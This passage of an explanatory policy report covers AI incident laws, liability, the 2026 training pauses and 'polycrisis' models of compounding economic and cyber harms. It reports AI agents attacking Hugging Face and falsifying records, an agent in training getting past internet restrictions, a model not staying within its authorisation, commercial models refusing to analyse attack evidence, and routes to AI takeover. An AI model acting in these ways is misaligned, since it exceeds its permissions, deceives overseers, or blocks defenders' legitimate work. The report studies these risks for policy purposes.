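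Laws in California and New York focus on the largest AI developers. In California, these developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. New York will allow 72 hours. The laws mainly address catastrophes, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The WannaCry attack cost the NHS £92 million, far below that damage threshold. An incident that injures nobody can still count in California if a model deceives its developer in a way that reveals a much higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified records during the Hugging Face attack, but it isn't clear that this qualifies.

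### Liability and insurance

In the earlier example, the maker of an AI assistant skipped $6 million of testing that would have cut the chance of a $100 million breach from 10 to 2 percent. It skipped the testing because its customers would have borne most of the damage. Courts could give developers more reason to test by holding careless ones liable, but software contracts usually limit what customers can claim. Victims who aren't customers can sue for negligence, though they have to show the developer fell short of reasonable care.

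New EU rules will make it easier for injured people to claim compensation from software makers. For products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. A missing security update can make a product defective. Only individuals can claim, so a patient hurt when a hospital's systems fail could sue the software's maker, but the hospital would need another legal basis to recover its own losses.

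Liability also does little to deter a company that can't pay. A start-up with only $5 million can't lose more than that in a $100 million breach, so testing would save it at most $400,000 on average, and it would still release the assistant straight away. The law could require the start-up to carry insurance for the full $100 million. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, this would cost about $10 million without the tests and $2 million with them, a saving that exceeds the cost of testing. This works only if the insurer can tell a good test from a bad one.

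Attacks that hit many customers at once are a further problem for insurers. An insurer that covered each of the 1,000 hospitals in the earlier example for $1 million would almost never face more than $25 million in claims a year if the hospitals ran separate booking systems. If they all rented the same system, the insurer would owe $1 billion in the year that system failed.

Insurers try to avoid covering the largest cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack, several refused to pay the drug company Merck, arguing that it was an act of war, and Merck did not win in a New Jersey appeals court until 2023. Lloyd's of London has since told its insurers to exclude catastrophic state-backed attacks from cyber policies. A government could agree to cover losses above a certain size, as the United States does for terrorism, and require basic security in return. Otherwise, taxpayers would be subsidising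 companies that rush to adopt systems without securing them.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also voluntarily paused or delayed some of their work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of this training until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

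OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions again. It paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

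At least part of the September pause had ended by 1 December, when AISI published tests in which GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, used tools for hours. OpenAI also moved on to a successor within about two months of shelving GPT-6.1, so that decision delayed its progress but did not stop it.

The shelved release is better evidence of restraint than the summer pauses. OpenAI gave up income from a nearly finished product because of its own tests, whereas it paused training in August only after its agents had broken into another company. It had ignored a clear warning in June, when stopping one test would have been much less disruptive. Outsiders also had few ways to check what had stopped or whether the new safeguards justified starting again. Companies seem willing to accept delays of weeks after a public embarrassment, but they may not accept a longer pause when a rival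 is about to overtake them.

### Control or distribution?

Barak argues in his Windows on Theory essay that measures against one danger can increase another. Restricting powerful models keeps them from attackers for a time, but distributing them widely helps defenders and prevents a small group from having abilities that nobody else can match or check. Barak thinks cybersecurity policy should put at least as much effort into helping defenders as into blocking attackers. He accepts some restrictions if they are narrow and address specific, measurable risks.

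Restrictions on AI models become less effective as the technology spreads. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The ARTEX attackers already preferred cheap models that anyone could get. Restrictions on the best models still help against attacks that only those models can carry out, but probably for months rather than years.

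In the meantime, restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders. Hugging Face had to analyse the July attack with an open model because commercial ones refused to handle the evidence. Access can also disappear without warning. In 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A hospital whose security depended on one of them would have needed a replacement immediately.

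Selective access also gives power to whoever does the selecting. Anthropic chose the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing mostly because an attack on them could affect a huge number of people. This is a sensible way to protect the public quickly, but it favours large institutions, and a rejected applicant has no obvious way to appeal. Barak worries more broadly that people with exclusive access to the best models could gain political power over everyone else. He wants courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models too, so they can keep watch on governments. Barak works for a company that sells such models, but his argument doesn't depend on who sells them.

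A developer can sometimes share the benefits of a model without sharing the model itself. Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos 5 to scan code that a customer owns and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, according to SecurityWeek. The customer can't direct the model at someone else's network. A small software company gets much of what a Glasswing partner gets, although Anthropic still decides who can use the service. The service also doesn't help a journalist or a court investigate a government.

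How long a release should be restricted depends partly on what defenders do with the time. If software makers are fixing hundreds of serious flaws a week and customers are installing the patches, another month makes a wide release considerably safer. If reports of flaws are piling up with volunteers, the extra time mainly lets rival developers catch up. In that case, funding maintainers and hospital IT staff would improve security more than either a longer restriction or a wider release.

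## How economic and cyber harms could worsen each other

The economic and cyber harms of a fast AI transition could do more total damage if they happened together than if they happened separately, because a government has only one cabinet and one budget, and the public will put up with only so much disruption. A government that could handle riots in March and a major cyberattack in September might fail at both if they came in the same week.

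### Bales's polycrisis model

The philosopher Adam Bales calls this kind of combination a polycrisis. In his model, AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, job losses and concentrated wealth, and these interact to make the total much worse than if each had happened alone. The combined harm in this model is severe enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses its long-term potential, for example through extinction or a lasting dictatorship.

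The last claim is by far the most speculative, but a mid-transition disaster doesn't require it. A month of riots and failed hospital computers would be a disaster even if the country later recovered completely.

Bales assumes that many governments and companies still share power, that people can use AI tools to keep up with events, and that no AI system pursues a goal without limit. These are roughly the conditions of a transition still in progress. He points out that getting through such a period well could matter even if it is short.

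Two harms can worsen each other directly. For example, poverty can make people more willing to believe disinformation. Bales emphasizes a more general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to any harm. He describes four ways this could happen.

Unemployment and inequality can break the social contract, leaving people with little reason to support the state. He bases this on Turchin's theory of frustrated would-be elites and a similar argument by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. People who no longer trust their government may also ignore its instructions during a blackout.

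Institutions can become overstretched. The evidence is best for this mechanism because it happened during Covid, which took up so much of Britain's medical, scientific and government resources that hospitals had little spare capacity at its peaks. A long series of smaller disasters can also wear people down until they stop believing that anything will help.

Wealthy people may be insulated from the harm and so do little about it. Someone with private health care has less reason to worry when a public hospital closes. This argument is more convincing for lost wages than for cyberattacks, since a private hospital may rent the same booking system as the public one.

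Poor public information can stop people agreeing on what has gone wrong. After an attack on a bank, for example, a false rumour that savings have vanished could do more damage than the attack. But Bales accepts that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far, so the concern is still mostly about what more capable AI could do.

### Why two manageable emergencies can become unmanageable

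Suppose a country has 100 units of response capacity. Responding to serious unrest takes 70 units, and responding to a large cyberattack takes 60. The country can handle either one alone, but if both happen at once, it needs 130 units and is 30 short.

The two emergencies can compete for resources even though riot police can't restore a database. Suppose that 40 of the units are police, 30 are technicians, and 30 are things both emergencies need, such as money and ministers' time. Handling the unrest takes the police and all the shared units, and handling the attack takes the technicians and all the shared units. When both happen together, they need the same 30 shared units, so the shortfall is still 30. Giving each emergency its own staff and budget would remove the shortfall, but the country would have to pay for 130 units and usually leave many of them idle.

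The speed of the transition affects how often emergencies overlap. If unrest and cyber emergencies each occur in 10 percent of weeks, and the two are independent, they coincide in 1 percent of weeks, or about one week every two years. If a fast transition makes each three times as common, they coincide in 9 percent of weeks, or nearly five weeks a year. They would overlap even more often if one helped to cause the other.

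### From cyberattack to unrest

A cyberattack that stopped unemployment payments during a wave of layoffs could easily lead to protests. Many people would lose their income on the same day, and they would know which office to blame.

An attack on one supplier can interrupt benefits in more than one state. In June 2022, a cyberattack on Geographic Solutions, which runs unemployment websites for American states, delayed payments in several of them. About 12,000 people in Tennessee relied on the affected system. No serious unrest followed, but national unemployment was only 3.6 percent, so the case doesn't show what would happen in a deep slump.

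In April 2022, a criminal group called Conti began attacking Costa Rica's public bodies, including the finance ministry. The attack disrupted teachers' pay, and some of those affected protested. Conti also threatened to overthrow the government and urged Costa Ricans to demonstrate until it paid the ransom. The government did not pay and was not overthrown, but the episode shows that attackers may deliberately try to cause unrest. They would have more success in a country where people were already angry.

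Public reactions can add to the damage from a cyberattack even without protests. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) describes the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The attackers locked the company's billing systems and did not touch the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations. Fuel ran short across the region, and panic buying made the shortage worse.

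### From unrest to slower recovery

Unrest could delay repairs by keeping technicians away from a damaged building, or by diverting police and money from the recovery. Rioters can also destroy infrastructure. In October 2019, protests in Chile that began over a rise in metro fares damaged more than 100 of Santiago's 136 metro stations, and some stayed closed well into 2020.

South Africa suffered both riots and a cyberattack in July 2021. About a third of its workforce was unemployed when the riots broke out, after the former president Jacob Zuma went to prison. More than 300 people died. The violence closed the main road from the port of Durban, and people wrecked mobile phone towers. On 22 July, a few days after the worst of the violence, a cyberattack hit Transnet, the state company that runs the country's ports, and disrupted its container terminals. The government said it was treating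 the two events as unrelated.

Transnet had largely restored its port operations within about two weeks. A country much poorer than the United States therefore got through two serious emergencies close together. It is unclear from this case whether the riots slowed the repairs, or what would have happened if the attack had come when the violence was at its worst. AI had no known part in any of these attacks, so they are evidence about how societies cope with such attacks but not about how often AI will contribute to them.

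### Accumulative risk, chaos and the "hot mess"

Several writers have described how smaller failures involving AI could combine to cause a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, where a superintelligence causes one overwhelming event, with "accumulative" risk, where smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her main addition to the capacity argument is the idea of a threshold. An attack that a healthy society would easily withstand might ruin one that had spent ten years losing jobs and trust.

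She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own over 70 percent of the world's wealth. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust from years of fake media hinders recovery. The story links the same harms as the South African case on a far larger scale, but it is invented, so it isn't evidence that the links would hold.

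Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites Covid, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Her example shows that a local problem can become a global one, but it only partly answers the objection, because most economies recovered within a few years.

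Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, puts more emphasis on time pressure. His essay *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) describes his median scenario for how a catastrophe would happen, though he thinks AI could also turn out very well. In this scenario, AI that can transform the economy becomes superintelligence within six months to three years, and the dangers of war, misuse, power grabs and rogue AI become serious at about the same time. Things can go wrong without anyone being unusually stupid or wicked, because each company and government acts understandably given its fears and blames somebody else for forcing it to act.

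He doesn't count unrest among the main dangers. He expects people to dislike AI for taking their jobs but not to form a movement strong enough to change AI's course. The campaigns against data centres suggest he may have underestimated how quickly people who dislike AI can organise, although most of those campaigners are worried about bills and water.

In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak uses "hot mess" to mean a bad outcome with many causes, none of them catastrophic alone. He compares it to the First World War, which grew into a four-year conflict that none of the participants had intended. He thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well, but if it doesn't, he guesses a hot mess will be the reason.

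He adds that a government's reaction can be one of the harms. In his example, people blame AI for job losses and delay the construction of data centres. Computing power runs short, and AI companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, which widens inequality. Then terrorists use AI in a moderate attack. The American government panics and restricts new models to research labs and national security. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. The start of this scenario is believable, since local pauses on data centres had already begun by 2026, but each later step requires several governments to choose badly.

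All these accounts depend on harms feeding back into each other. Suppose an initial harm of size *H* causes further harm of *rH*, which causes *r*²*H*, and so on. The total is

$$H + rH + r^2H + \dots = \frac{H}{1-r}$$

as long as *r* is between −1 and 1. If *H* is 10 and *r* is 0.5, the total is 20. If *r* is 0.9, it is 100, and if *r* reaches 1, the harm keeps growing without limit. A negative *r* means that people respond by correcting the problem, so an *r* of −0.5 brings the total down to about 7.

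Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People also resist, bargain and change the rules, which would lower *r* and could make it negative. This criticism is fair, but his own account is only somewhat reassuring, because he thinks upheaval could push AI's development in almost any direction. A government might crush a revolt and become more entrenched, or a successful revolt might turn against AI companies or the people trying to restrain them. Nobody has measured *r*, and it could differ between countries or change during a crisis.

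### When a smaller disaster prevents a larger one

A limited disaster might lead to reforms that prevent a bigger one. People who write about AI risk call such an event a warning shot. Bales accepts that a dramatic accident could encourage careful regulation, but he doubts that a full polycrisis would help, because it would damage the institutions that would have to respond.

Shocks sometimes produce useful reforms. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. *Warning Shots* recounts that Congress passed a large education bill within a year, and that the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled by 1959. But Sputnik hurt nobody, and it fed an exaggerated fear that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. The attack on Colonial Pipeline is a closer comparison. Within three weeks of it, the American government issued its first mandatory cybersecurity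 rules for pipelines, including a requirement to report attacks within 12 hours.

Covid shows that greater harm does not necessarily bring better reform. It caused 15 million to 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater for new diseases or clean the air in buildings.

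A shock can also lead to bad laws. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the National Security Agency later relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no case in which this programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. Barak worries that panic could keep AI out of health care while hurrying it into autonomous weapons.

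According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an event that prompts effective action must, among other things, be sudden and surprising, noticeably affect people's lives, and clearly involve AI. It must also make people want restraint, and someone must have a workable policy ready. The essay supports a halt to the development of more powerful general AI, so its standard for effective action is high. A law requiring hospitals to keep offline backups would not meet that standard, but it could still prevent a mid-transition disaster.

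Job losses do badly on this test because they build up slowly and economists still dispute how many AI has caused. A cyberattack is more sudden, but its effect on daily life seems to matter more than its technical sophistication. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but only for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. Americans who queued for petrol in 2021 had much more reason to remember the Colonial Pipeline attack. Even when an attack is memorable, the natural response to one that used AI is to buy more AI for defence, which may well be sensible but doesn't slow the AI transition.

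The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 met some of these conditions. OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and the story was surprising enough to get attention. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether it would finally lead to safety regulation. A policy researcher quoted by Common Dreams called it "a quintessential warning shot". *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing, and that fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. But most people lost nothing in the attack, and requests for information don't make the next test safer. OpenAI's pauses that summer were voluntary and short.

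Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* (2025) that smaller disasters won't bring reform by themselves. The record mostly supports her. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* makes the more hopeful point that an incident can open discussion of measures that had seemed politically impossible. Both can be right, because people can use that opportunity only if they have already prepared a policy. If a legislature had a tested plan for automatic benefits or hospital backups, it could pass it in the weeks after an attack. Without a plan, it would be more likely to pass whatever looked toughest.

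Reform also uses response capacity. In the illustration, a cyberattack alone leaves 40 units free for investigating the failure and writing better rules. If unrest happens at the same time, none are left. Exhausted countries do sometimes reform. Britain planned much of its welfare state during the Second World War, though its government was still working and had broad public support. Countries therefore seem more likely to learn something useful from separate, moderate disasters than from several at once.

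### Effects on the long-run outcome

Bales describes three routes from a polycrisis to a permanent bad outcome. The first is an extreme concentration of power. A weakened state may be unable to restrain the few people or companies with the best AI, or it may fall to a coup whose leaders then use AI to watch and control everyone else. Riots and cyberattacks would also give an elected government a reason to claim emergency powers that it might not give back.

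In the second, people gradually hand over control to AI systems. A government that is 30 units short has a strong reason to let AI process benefit claims and run its networks, and this might help, since AI could increase a state's capacity as well as strain it. But the government might find it hard to take the work back later, because the shortage would return. AI systems may also pursue whatever is easy to measure. A system rewarded for closing claims quickly could reject people who need help, and officials who had lost the skills to do the work themselves might struggle to correct it.

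The third route is a takeover by AI systems that seek power. A polycrisis lowers the level of ability they would need to succeed, though it doesn't cause them to seek power. An AI system that couldn't defeat a well-run society might defeat one that had already given it control of important networks and could no longer agree on how to respond.

A crisis could also improve the long-run outcome. Fear of further unrest after the Swing riots may have helped extend the vote in Britain. If an early AI disaster led governments to share the gains from AI more widely and secure the systems everyone relies on, they would be better prepared for more powerful AI.

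Bales's argument doesn't give a probability for a catastrophic polycrisis, and he says he hasn't shown that one is even more likely than not. He compares his work to NASA studying how a space mission might fail, to identify the problems worth preparing for. He deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help, such as by strengthening cyber defence, so his argument can't weigh the good outcomes against the bad.

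A plausible story is a poor guide to the odds. If a story has five steps and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 3 percent chance of coming true. But if there are 20 independent stories like it, the chance that at least one comes true is about 47 percent. Nobody knows how many such stories there are, how likely each step is, or how far the stories depend on the same causes.

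Researchers could get better evidence about whether emergencies worsen each other by comparing how long cities take to recover from cyberattacks when they are also dealing with riots, floods or a budget crisis, and when they aren't. If recovery took much longer during another emergency, even among cities with similar computers and budgets, that would support the capacity argument and help show how large a reserve a country needs.
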